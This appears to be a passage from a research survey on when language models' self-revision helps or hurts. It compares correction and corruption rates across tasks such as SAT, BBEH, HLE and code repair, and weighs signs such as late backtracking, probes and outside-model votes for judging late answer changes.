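Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured how five models revised their answers on several kinds of task. Each model answered a question and was then prompted to review its answer without outside help. One task, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions, and they used only the multiple-choice ones.

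Stav and colleagues report gains and losses as shares of all questions. Converting these to correction and corruption rates gives:

| Model (correction / corruption) | SAT | BBEH, written answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
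| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost a right answer on SAT, but it lost more than a third of its right answers on the multiple-choice part of BBEH and three quarters on HLE. Some of these rates are based on few answers: Gemini Pro's perfect correction rate on SAT comes from seven formulas, and Haiku started with only 22 right answers on HLE. The first four models scored 10–17% on HLE before revising, roughly what guessing among six to ten options would give, so many of the right answers they lost were probably lucky guesses.

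These figures allow a rough test of the wider proposal. If a researcher had taken each model's rates from SAT and used them to predict its accuracy on HLE after revision, the predictions for the first four models would have been between 54% and 77%. The real figures were between 12.5% and 23.5%. (Gemini Pro doesn't allow this test, because Stav and colleagues had to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro before HLE.)

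The two parts of BBEH are much more alike, and predictions between them are more accurate. Rates from the written answers predict accuracy on the multiple-choice questions with an average error of 3.2 points. But assuming that revision changes nothing gives a smaller error of 2.5 points.

Part of the gap between SAT and the other tasks may come from the prompts. On SAT, the second prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. On BBEH and HLE, the model first wrote a critique and then revised its answer in a separate step. This difference affects comparisons of rates between tasks, but Stav and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect their conclusions, because they compare accuracy before and after revision on the same task. The prompts can't explain the differences between BBEH and HLE, because both followed the same steps.

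The second attempts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected avoid this problem, because the researchers added the same cue on maths problems and crossword clues. If the maths rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B had held on the crosswords, its accuracy there would have risen from 9.7% to 28.5%, but it rose to 10.2%.

The 0.5% limit on the corruption rate that Liu and Meng found might seem to offer a simpler rule for all tasks. They base it on two sets of maths problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Besides o3-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o4-mini stayed level, while the other five models lost accuracy. (That makes eight models, although Liu and Meng give the number as seven.)

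The results from Stav and colleagues don't fit this rule. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 lost 17 of its 27 right answers (63%) but corrected 30 wrong ones, so it still gained 6.5 points. The 0.5% limit makes sense where a model starts with nearly all its answers right. At 95% accuracy, a model with a corruption rate of 0.5% needs a correction rate of 9.5% to break even. The break-even condition carries over between tasks, but only because it is arithmetic.

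### Does it matter how easily the model can check an answer?

Stav and colleagues suspected that revision helps most where the model can check its answer or where the question takes a lot of reasoning. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the 23 sub-tasks of BBEH on both, then compared the scores with the average gain from revision. The gain correlated with ease of checking (0.65) and amount of reasoning (0.54), but barely with starting accuracy (0.05), so starting accuracy doesn't explain the pattern.

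Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and by 13.4 on puzzles about who is lying. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on recommending films and by 3.4 on recognising sarcasm. Accuracy fell on three of the four sub-tasks rated hardest to check and hardly changed on the fourth.

The pattern is only rough. The house puzzles gained the most accuracy but scored only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking, and a task on geometric shapes lost accuracy despite scoring 90 for reasoning. Each sub-task had only about 40 questions, and two language models supplied the scores. Still, the pattern is the best available hint about why the rates differ. A question about a model's preferences would probably score close to the film recommendations.

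How often a model changes its answer depends on the task. Stav and colleagues also had the models play word games. When told to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2% of its guesses in Hangman and 30% in Wordle, but 99% of its clues in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. Codenames has no single right clue, and Haiku's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed between 38% and 85% of their clues, and all scored higher afterwards. The fall may therefore be specific to Haiku, but Stav and colleagues warn that revision may encourage models to replace answers needlessly when there is no clear right one.

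All of these studies asked for a second look at a finished answer, but losses also vary by task within traces. In the forced-answer results from Ballon and colleagues and from *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, losses were roughly twice as common on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU-Pro. The models' loss rates differed, but all were higher on GPQA Diamond, possibly just because the models all guess more often on harder questions.

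### Revising a program with and without tests

Reitich's programming experiment measured only how often revision broke working programs. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 basic Python tasks, and Reitich had it revise the 357 that worked but not the 603 that failed their tests. Llama broke 28 of the working programs (8%), or 100 (28%) when it also saw material by Mistral. For revision to increase the total number of working programs, Llama would have had to repair more than 28 of the failed ones (5%) in the first case and more than 100 (17%) in the second.

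The 28% is close to the 27% of right answers that Llama lost in arithmetic after reading Mistral's solutions, but this one match is weak evidence that a corruption rate can carry over from maths to code. It could easily be a coincidence, because Llama solved the arithmetic problems afresh but revised its own programs in Python.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four models had five rounds to fix their programs on 50 competitive-programming problems, and all four improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from no working programs to eight, a correction rate of 16% over the five rounds. Because it started with none, its result can't show how often repairs break working programs. The initial zero was partly due to strict input and output rules, so some repairs may have fixed only the format and not the method. The study calls this test exploratory because of its size.

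If the model can run the tests, it can keep any version that passes. The corruption rate is then zero by design, provided the tests catch every fault that matters. Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from an answer key when they tested GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers without the key, it lost a net eight right answers. With the key, it revised only its nine wrong answers, and its score rose from 191 to 195. As Reitich points out, that rise must have come from exactly four corrections and no losses. Tests can serve as the answer key for a program, though a programmer usually has only some of the tests that a benchmark uses for marking.

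Tests also give the model evidence that something is wrong. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a placebo-controlled design with small code models to separate the effect of this evidence from the effect of seeing the failed program again, since a test report provides both. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the study attributes the benefit to the evidence of failure. This fits with Jin and Chen's (2025) earlier finding that models cannot reliably check their own code against a written description of what it should do.

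A test result applies only to the version of the program that the model ran. If a model tidies up a function after the tests pass, it may break the program and still rely on the earlier pass as proof that the program works. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tries to prevent this by tying each piece of evidence to the version it describes. It also counts both repairs and breakages, whereas studies of code repair often report only the final success rate.

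Being able to run code may make less difference than expected. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compared program repair with and without running code and found that agents completed most repairs in a single edit. Commercial coding agents that were free to run code edited the program after a run in 49% of cases (68% for Claude Code and 31% for Codex). Some output didn't help them repair the program, such as an error about a missing package or a timeout with no sign of the cause. Even when the output revealed a fault, the agents often failed to fix it. One reason may be that a failed test doesn't show which line is wrong.

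None of this gives a pair of rates for a reasoning model or coding agent revising programs with and without tests. That comparison would require starting both conditions from the same programs, some passing and some failing, and marking every version with a hidden set of tests.

### Do lower scores at higher effort show late losses?

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons, and some publish scores at each setting. Anthropic sets Claude Opus 4.8 to "high" by default. It says the model spends more tokens at the higher settings, "extra" and "max", "to get better results".

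More tokens don't always bring better results. The model's system card charts its performance on SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. According to Anthropic, the pass rate peaks at extra-high effort, with maximum effort "performing comparably". This result prompted *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, which treats it as a drop in accuracy. Both descriptions can be true if the drop is small. The model scored 64.3% at minimum effort, matching its predecessor's best score, and 69.2% at maximum effort, so the extra effort added only about 5 points.

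The post finds similar drops in the charts for other Anthropic models. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did worse at maximum effort than at extra-high. On DeepSearchQA, which asks models to search for complete lists of answers, Mythos 5 did worse at high effort than at medium, and Mythos Preview did worse at maximum than at high.

Such a drop doesn't show that the model reached a right answer and then abandoned it, because each setting is a separate run in which the model may take a different approach from the start. Suppose it solves 700 of 1,000 tasks at extra-high effort and 690 at maximum. Because its output varies between runs, it could have solved 100 tasks only at extra-high and 90 only at maximum, which would account for the whole drop even if the model never changed an answer late in a trace.

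Higher effort can also lower a score for practical reasons. On the proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic used high effort because higher settings sometimes exceeded the token limit. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, a slower model finishes fewer tasks within the fixed time limit. On DeepSearchQA, a model that keeps searching may find and keep every right answer but lower its score by adding wrong ones.

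Scores that rise with effort can also hide late losses. If a model gains 60 right answers by working longer but abandons 20 others, its score still rises by 40. To find the losses, a researcher would have to look for earlier answers in the higher-effort traces, either by extracting them or by forced answering.

### Which published rates can be compared?

The table lists the main rates by task, including some from earlier sections. Rates measured by different procedures can't be compared directly, even when the tasks are similar.

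| Task | Models | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Procedure | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.2; Mistral | 40%; 80% | 27%; 6% | Reitich: second attempt after reading the other model's solution | The two models with each other |
| School maths | Llama 3.2, with Qwen 2.5 choosing | 12% | 2% | Reitich: choice between two solutions | No other row |
| Basic Python | Llama 3.2 | Not measured | 8% | Reitich: revision of passing programs, without other material | No other row |
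| Competitive programming | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | No passing programs to break | *How Many Tries Does It Take?*: five rounds of repair | No other row |
| SAT | Five, mostly closed | 50–100% | 0–6% | Stav and colleagues: prompted review | BBEH and HLE, loosely |
| BBEH, both formats | The same five | 9–27% | 0.5–38% | Stav and colleagues: critique, then revision | HLE |
| HLE | The same, with an older Gemini Pro | 10–19% | 27–77% | Stav and colleagues: critique, then revision | BBEH |
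| Maths problems | Three small open models | 22–34% | 17–37% | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro: second attempt after a cue | Crosswords |
| Crossword clues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7% | 62% | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro: second attempt after a cue | Maths problems, same model |
| GPQA Diamond | Five open models | Not given | Losses on 7–11% of all questions | Ballon and colleagues: forced answers before and after the trace | MMLU-Pro |
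| MMLU-Pro | The same five | Not given | Losses on 4–5% of all questions | Ballon and colleagues: forced answers before and after the trace | GPQA Diamond |

Only the last two rows concern changes within a trace, and in both, the earlier answer is the model's guess before it does any reasoning. Kang and colleagues, among others, have counted changes between stated answers in maths traces, but there are hardly any comparable counts for code or science.

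Very little has been published about late changes in the strongest closed models. Their developers usually keep the full traces private or show users only a summary, so outside researchers can't extract the candidate answers or cut the trace short and force an answer. Researchers can still ask a model to review a finished answer, as Liu and Meng did with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that reasons at length may already have made its useful corrections before it answers, and a review can't measure those.

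Outsiders can partly get around this by studying coding agents. An agent edits files as it works, so a researcher can save every version of the program and run hidden tests on each one, without access to the reasoning. This would measure gains and losses for closed models doing real work, though it would miss any change the agent made before writing the code. Developers could do better because they hold the full traces, and could publish counts of changed answers alongside the scores they already report for each effort setting.

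## Which signs separate good late changes from bad ones?

No single sign reliably separates good late changes from bad ones. Backtracking near the end of a trace is more common when the final answer is wrong, and a model's internal activity gives some indication of which answers are right. In the one model tested, the model's own choice between its two answers was almost worthless as a sign. The answers of other models that solved the question without seeing either answer were somewhat more useful.

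The correction and corruption rates can't show whether a particular change is good, because the first applies only to answers already known to be wrong and the second only to answers already known to be right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls these rates "RecoveryRate" and "HarmRate". Someone who sees a model replace 28 with 24, without knowing the correct answer, can't tell which rate applies. A useful sign has to be visible without the correct answer, in the trace, in the model's activations or in what happens when someone asks again.

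### Backtracking near the end of a trace

A model that has fixed a slip can usually finish quickly, while one that is lost keeps revising. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, tested whether the timing of revisions reflects this difference. They had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 AIME problems 100 times each. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored every line of the 6,000 traces for backtracking, which covers retracting a conclusion, redoing a derivation or abandoning an approach. A line ending in "Let me check" scored 15, and "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" scored 70.

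They group the minimum scores into four levels:

| Level | A line counts if it scores at least | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Ordinary checking, found in nearly every trace |
| 2 | 20, 30 or 40 | Doubt about a step, or a decision to redo it |
| 3 | 50 or 60 | Clear reconsideration |
| 4 | 70 | Contradiction or a fresh start, which is rare |

Dividing each trace into 20 equal parts allowed short and long traces to be compared. In the last part, on the 2024 problems, Level 2 backtracks made up 4–5% of lines in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. The ranges come from the three minimum scores within Level 2. Level 3 backtracks made up about 2% of lines in correct traces and about 10% in wrong ones. The 2025 problems showed the same pattern with smaller figures.

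A Level 2 backtrack in the last part of a trace is a fairly strong sign of a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B got 73% of its 2024 attempts right. If a line picked at random from the last part of a trace is a Level 2 backtrack, the chance of a right answer drops to about 35%, assuming that part has as many lines in wrong traces as in correct ones. But hard problems may cause both the backtracking and the wrong answers, so backtracking may be a weaker sign when comparing two attempts at the same problem. Any trace cut off by a length limit would also end in the middle of a revision and usually count as wrong.

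Earlier backtracking is a poor sign of failure. At Level 2, at least 93% of correct traces contain a backtrack, and the first one tends to come sooner than in wrong traces (after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems). A single severe backtrack is also weak evidence of failure. About 55% of lines that scored between 60 and 70 came from wrong traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compare this with the 27% of traces that were wrong, but wrong traces are much longer, so they contain far more than 27% of all lines, perhaps close to half.

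Length also explains much of their result on "bursts", groups of backtracks that follow one another within 500 words. At Level 2, wrong traces had about 4.7 bursts and correct ones about 1.8, but the median wrong trace was 2.6 times as long as the median correct one, so bursts were about equally frequent per word. At Level 3, wrong traces had more than three times as many bursts as correct ones on the 2024 problems, which length alone doesn't explain.

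A word limit works about as well as the more elaborate signs. On the 2024 problems, discarding every trace above 10,000 words left a set that was 82.9% correct. Discarding traces by a score based on bursts left a set that was 77.8% correct, even though it discarded more traces. On the 2025 problems, both sets were 68.0% correct.

All of this concerns backtracking in general, which often leaves the answer unchanged. For a late change of answer, it is natural to look at what the model does next. If it moves from 28 to 24 and then finishes, the change looks better than if it goes on to doubt 24 as well. *Last Step Matters* (2026) has related evidence from agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. The agent's stated confidence at the last step was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run in successful runs, and 6 points below it in failed runs. Confidence became informative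 only once the agent had stopped switching between approaches.

The same may not hold for every reasoning model. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models trained in different ways. With one method, on-policy distillation, wrong traces could become more confident than right ones late in the reasoning. A researcher would therefore have to check, for each model, whether higher late confidence goes with right or wrong answers.

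### Does the change name a real mistake?

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, provides a rough test of whether a change is more trustworthy when the model names a definite error. Five models without extended reasoning reviewed their finished answers, correcting 233 wrong answers and making 342 right answers wrong. Nearly all the corrections came from catching an identifiable error: 29% in a formula, 25% in a calculation, 24% in a concept, 15% in reading the question and 4% in extracting the answer.

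But in 70% of the losses, the model also named an error, criticising a correct answer for a fault that wasn't there. This gives about 238 losses with a named fault, against about 225 gains, so a change made for a specific reason was about as likely to hurt as to help. That is still better than the overall record, in which 41% of these changes were gains.

To use this sign, a reader has to check that the stated fault is real. This is easy in the counting problem, because the reader can look for the words "but not of both" in the question. It is harder when the stated fault is a wrong formula, since judging that may take as much skill as solving the problem.

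Admitting uncertainty is a weak sign. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) ranked behaviours in traces by how strongly they correlated with correct answers. Expressing well-judged confidence came first and acknowledging uncertainty came last. The paper notes that these are only correlations, because a model already on a good path may both sound suitably confident and get the answer right.

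### What probes can detect

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token. To build one, a researcher records activations from many traces, labels each recording with a known fact, such as the answer the model eventually gave, and fits the classifier (often just a weighted sum of the numbers) to predict that label. The probe can then estimate the probability of a label at any point in a new trace, without interrupting the model.

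What a probe measures depends on its labels. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict the model's own final answer to a four-option question. A jump in the prediction from B to C means the model is now most likely to finish with C, whether or not C is right.

These probes helped to test whether written reconsiderations reflect real changes inside DeepSeek-R1. Of 522 traces on general-knowledge questions, 215 were "high confidence", meaning that the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout. A second model marked every step where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in high-confidence traces and 4.5% in the others, so they still occurred when the probe found no wavering, but about half as often. This is a weaker contrast than the claim in the paper's abstract that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large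 shifts of belief.

The timing matched even less well. *Reasoning Theater* counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, then looked for written reconsiderations in the next ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on the general-knowledge questions, but there was no such pattern on GPQA Diamond. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. Changing the length of the window or the size of the shift altered the results considerably.

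Individual traces can still give convincing evidence that a relevant fact prompted a real change of mind. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the text turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the written answer and the probe's prediction changed to a new option.

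A real change of mind can also be a mistake. If a model came to read "but not of both" as only a reminder to avoid double counting, its belief could move from 24 to 28 just as sharply. A belief probe can help rule out changes that happen only in the text, but it can't distinguish a correction from a new error.

To tell good late changes from bad ones, a researcher needs a probe trained on whether answers are right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained such probes on a small DeepSeek model solving maths problems. The probes predicted whether the next candidate answer would be right, even from activations recorded before the model had finished writing it.

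Part of this success may come from recognising hard questions. A probe that scores every answer to an easy question highly and every answer to a hard one poorly will look accurate overall, but it can't choose between two answers to the same question, such as 28 and 24. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two abilities. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for question difficulty, but they still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question, which is what matters for a late change.

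*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* tried to use probes to stop a model from losing right answers. It trained four probes on Gemma 4-12b-it, using activations from nine points in each of 1,500 traces. One predicted whether the current answer was right. The others predicted whether the answer would change later, whether it would change to a wrong one, and whether the model held a right answer that it would later lose. Whenever the probe raised an alarm, the model stopped and gave its current answer.

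The probe for any future change was the most accurate at its own task but the least useful for deciding when to stop, because a coming change may be a gain. The probe for future losses worked best, but it raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions where Gemma had lost a right answer. The author had used the answer key to pick out those questions, which made up about 15% of the total. The gain over all questions would therefore be under one percentage point, before subtracting any good changes that stopping early prevented. The small gain may be partly due to the training data. Only 8% of the examples showed a coming loss, and in most of those the model had held the right answer with low confidence.

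### A conflict with the first guess

Knowing why a model reconsiders might also help to judge the result. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a snap guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps reconsidering when its reasoning leads to a different answer. If so, reconsidering is a reaction to the disagreement and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has noticed a flaw in its reasoning.

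The researchers estimated each model's snap guess by making it answer 64 times without reasoning, then measured how far those answers were from the one it reached by reasoning. For three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems, traces in the half with the larger gap were 21–43% longer than those in the other half. Harder questions don't seem to explain this, because the models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves. Most of the extra length came after that answer.

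Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tested whether the guess causes the extra reasoning. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it reached its first answer. The model could still read its own working but could no longer reread the question and return to the guess. The reasoning after the first answer became 31–53% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, from 11 to 14 correct out of 30 on AIME 2025. Much of the improvement came from traces that had previously got stuck repeating themselves.

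Deleting the question removes the snap guess, but it also prevents the model from checking its answer against the wording. A model that had written 28 could no longer return to "but not of both" unless it had copied those words into its working. The shorter traces may therefore have lost some useful checks along with the needless ones.

The other intervention changed the guess directly. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave an answer to each letter-counting question, worded 50 different ways. The statements were false for 500 questions where the guess and the reasoning had agreed closely, and true for 500 where they had disagreed most. As a control, they trained the model on similar statements about other questions.

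| Questions | Statements used in training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess close to reasoned answer | False, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Guess close to reasoned answer | False, about the same questions | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Guess far from reasoned answer | True, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Guess far from reasoned answer | True, about the same questions | 412.1 | 76.6% |

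Planting a wrong guess made the traces 28% longer, and planting a correct one made them 31% shorter. This is better evidence of a cause than the deletion test, because the question stayed in place. Accuracy also changed, so a planted guess sometimes affected the final answer as well as the amount of reconsidering.

This suggests another sign, which is whether a late change moves towards or away from the snap guess. On the 2024 AIME problems, the three models' most common direct answers were right at most 3% of the time, while their reasoned answers were right 63–77% of the time. A late return to the guess on such a problem would be suspicious. On multiple-choice questions the guess is right more often, so returning to it would be less suspicious. Dang and colleagues measured reasoning length and final-answer accuracy, but didn't score changes towards or away from the guess. They restrict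 their account to answers that are numbers or fixed options, since a "guess" on an open-ended task isn't yet well defined.

### Asking the model which answer is right

The model's own choice between the two answers would be an easier sign to obtain, but it rarely went against the late change in the test by Shen and Yao described earlier. Qwen3-8B chose its later answer in 95.1% of disagreements on MMLU-Pro and in 97.7% on MuSR, a set of puzzles based on short stories.

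Their percentages imply the following counts for the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was right:

| | MMLU-Pro | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Later answer right | 26 | 16 |
| Model chose it | 25 | 15 |
| Earlier answer right | 15 | 18 |
| Model chose it | 1 | 0 |

The model made 26 correct choices out of 41 on MMLU-Pro and 15 out of 34 on MuSR. Always taking the later answer would have given 26 and 16, so asking the model to choose added nothing. Its confidence didn't help identify the wrong choices either, because it gave them a probability of nearly 100%.

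*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a mechanism that could produce such confidence. In its experiment, a model that handles images and text answered a question, reasoned further and answered again, with everything so far kept in its context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1, because the model was by then predicting text that followed from its own earlier conclusion. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3-8B, which had two conflicting answers to choose from, but it is a reason to distrust a model's confidence in an answer it has just argued for.

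Models also prefer the later answer when they judge another model's work. When Shen and Yao gave both full traces to three other models, the majority chose the later answer over 90% of the time. The researchers then had Qwen3-8B summarise each trace at about the same length. With the summaries, the reviewers chose the later answer 62% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 70% on MuSR, so the longer argument had probably swayed them before. But they also more often rejected later answers that were right. Overall, they did slightly better with the summaries than with the full traces on MuSR, and worse on MMLU-Pro.

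Hiding both answers from the models that settle a disagreement helped. In the method Shen and Yao propose, when the earlier and later answers differ, three different models solve the question from scratch. If two of them agree on a third answer, the method uses that one. Otherwise, it uses whichever original answer has more support. Across seven sets of questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.5% to 75.0%, using the outside models on about 17% of questions.

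On the disagreements themselves, the outside models still got only a little over half right:

| Questions | Three different models | Three fresh attempts by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 56% | 51% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54% | 19% |
| MuSiQue | 55% | 25% |

Fresh attempts by the same model did much worse on the last two sets, which require combining facts from several passages. Shen and Yao's explanation is that a model that misreads a passage once will tend to misread it again. But the outside models included one with 70 billion parameters, so part of the benefit may come from asking a stronger model. Expanding the panel from three models to five brought no improvement. There were only 43 disagreements on MuSR and 26 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so these percentages are rough.

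### From signs to a probability

Since each sign is weak, a researcher would want to combine them into one probability that a given change is right. Logistic regression is the standard tool. The researcher collects late changes on checkable tasks, records the signs for each as numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and marks whether the later answer was right. The method then finds the weights b that best fit:

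ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the later answer is right. Suppose the fit gives b₀ = 0.5 and weights of −1.0 if the model backtracks again after the change, +0.8 if the stated mistake is real, and +1.5 if outside models reach the later answer independently. A change with both favourable signs and no further backtracking scores 2.8, so p is 94%. A change with only the unfavourable sign scores −0.5, so p is 38%.

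Late backtracking, long traces and disagreement among outside models all become more common on hard questions, so the researcher has to fit the signs' weights jointly. Treating the signs as independent would count the same difficulty three times.

A later answer with a 38% chance of being right may still be a better choice than the earlier one, since both may be wrong. The earlier answer needs its own estimate. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It trains a reader of a model's internal states to estimate, among other things, whether an answer forced now would be right and whether continuing will end in a right answer. Just before a change, a developer could compare those two probabilities to decide whether to stop the model or let it continue.

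The model's stated confidence could be another sign, but how useful it is depends on training. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On one set of maths problems, the smaller model's average confidence rose from 79% to 84% when its answer was right and fell from 63% to 55% when it was wrong. The larger model's average confidence fell in both cases, by 7 points when it was right and 27 when it was wrong. For the larger model, a drop in confidence was therefore a useful warning only if it was larger than usual.

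#### Checking the probabilities

The probabilities are calibrated if changes given 70% turn out right about 70% of the time. To check this, the researcher applies the finished formula to changes that played no part in fitting it and groups them by predicted probability. An invented test with 200 changes might give:

| Predicted probability | Changes | Later answer right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
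| 90% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 70 | 42 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 50 | 22 | 44% | 4 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of changes in each group. Here it is 0.065, or 6.5 points. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) used this measure on the stated confidence of two recent closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On logic problems, Claude's ECE was 0.341 before it solved the problem and 0.472 afterwards. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so confidence after reasoning would be a poor sign for this model and task.

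A formula can have a low ECE without separating good changes from bad ones. In the invented test, 132 of the 200 later answers were right, so a formula that gave every change 66% would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score also depends on how well a formula separates the two. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the later answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower is better. The constant formula scores 0.224 and the one in the table scores 0.202, so the signs help a little.

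A well-calibrated score is also not necessarily good for choosing between answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fitted a logistic probe on 10,000 trivia questions and tested it on four sets of factual questions, three of them from other sources. The probe was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But when used to pick the best of ten answers to one question, it did about as well as taking the most common answer. A test of late changes should therefore also count how often the right answer gets the higher of the two probabilities.

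The held-out changes must come from different problems, not just from different traces. If a model attempts a problem 100 times and half of the traces are used to fit the formula, the formula can seem to detect bad changes in the other half only because attempts at that problem usually fail. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi avoid this in the logistic score they use to filter traces. When they score a trace, they leave out all 100 attempts at the same problem when fitting the weights and choosing the cut-off.

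Such a test needs a lot of data. The 10-point gap in the middle row of the table could be chance, because with 70 changes the share can easily be off by 11 points in either direction. If a model changed its answer in 4% of traces, collecting even these 200 changes would take 5,000 traces, on top of those used for fitting.

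## What is known about late changes of preference, and what can stand in for a right answer?

Turning on reasoning changes few of a model's moral verdicts, and it can make an economic choice depend more on the order of the options. Neither result shows whether the changes were improvements, because these questions have no answer key. Researchers could use other tests instead, such as asking people or rewording the question, but each can pass a bad change or reject a good one.

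Some studies compare a model's choice without reasoning to its choice with reasoning. The two can differ without a late change, since the trace may have favoured the same option throughout. Other studies force a choice at many points within one trace, which does reveal changes along the way, but the studies described here use games in which a program can calculate the best move.

### Moral verdicts with and without reasoning

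*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. The scenarios included runaway trolleys, taboos that harm nobody and policy questions such as predictive policing. Each model had to choose between two verdicts and name the ethical framework behind its choice, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their results) or deontological (judging them by duties and rules). Madur asked each question three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

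| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so it had little room to change its verdict. Gemini still reasoned a little in its "off" setting, which may have hidden some changes.

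Chance probably accounts for some of the changes in the table. Even within one mode, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. At that rate, two sets of three answers in the same mode would have different majorities on up to about 5 scenarios. The framework varied on up to 22 scenarios, which would give roughly 15 changes by the same calculation. Greater noise in the framework labels may therefore explain why they changed more often than the verdicts, a difference Madur attributes to reasoning.

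Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and verdicts that vary by chance would tend to agree more on a second try. On the other 79 scenarios, all five models had agreed without reasoning, so agreement couldn't rise, and with reasoning one model disagreed with the rest on four of them. Madur acknowledges that the rise wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

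### A stronger pull towards one position

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had models choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. Most of its tests allowed no reasoning, but one required four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

The paper measures position bias by showing each pair of portfolios in both orders. A model without position bias favours the same portfolio both times, so any average advantage for the first place is bias. If two portfolios are equally attractive and the bias is α, the model chooses the first one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−α). The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the measured averages.

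| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | First of two equal options chosen, without | First of two equal options chosen, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

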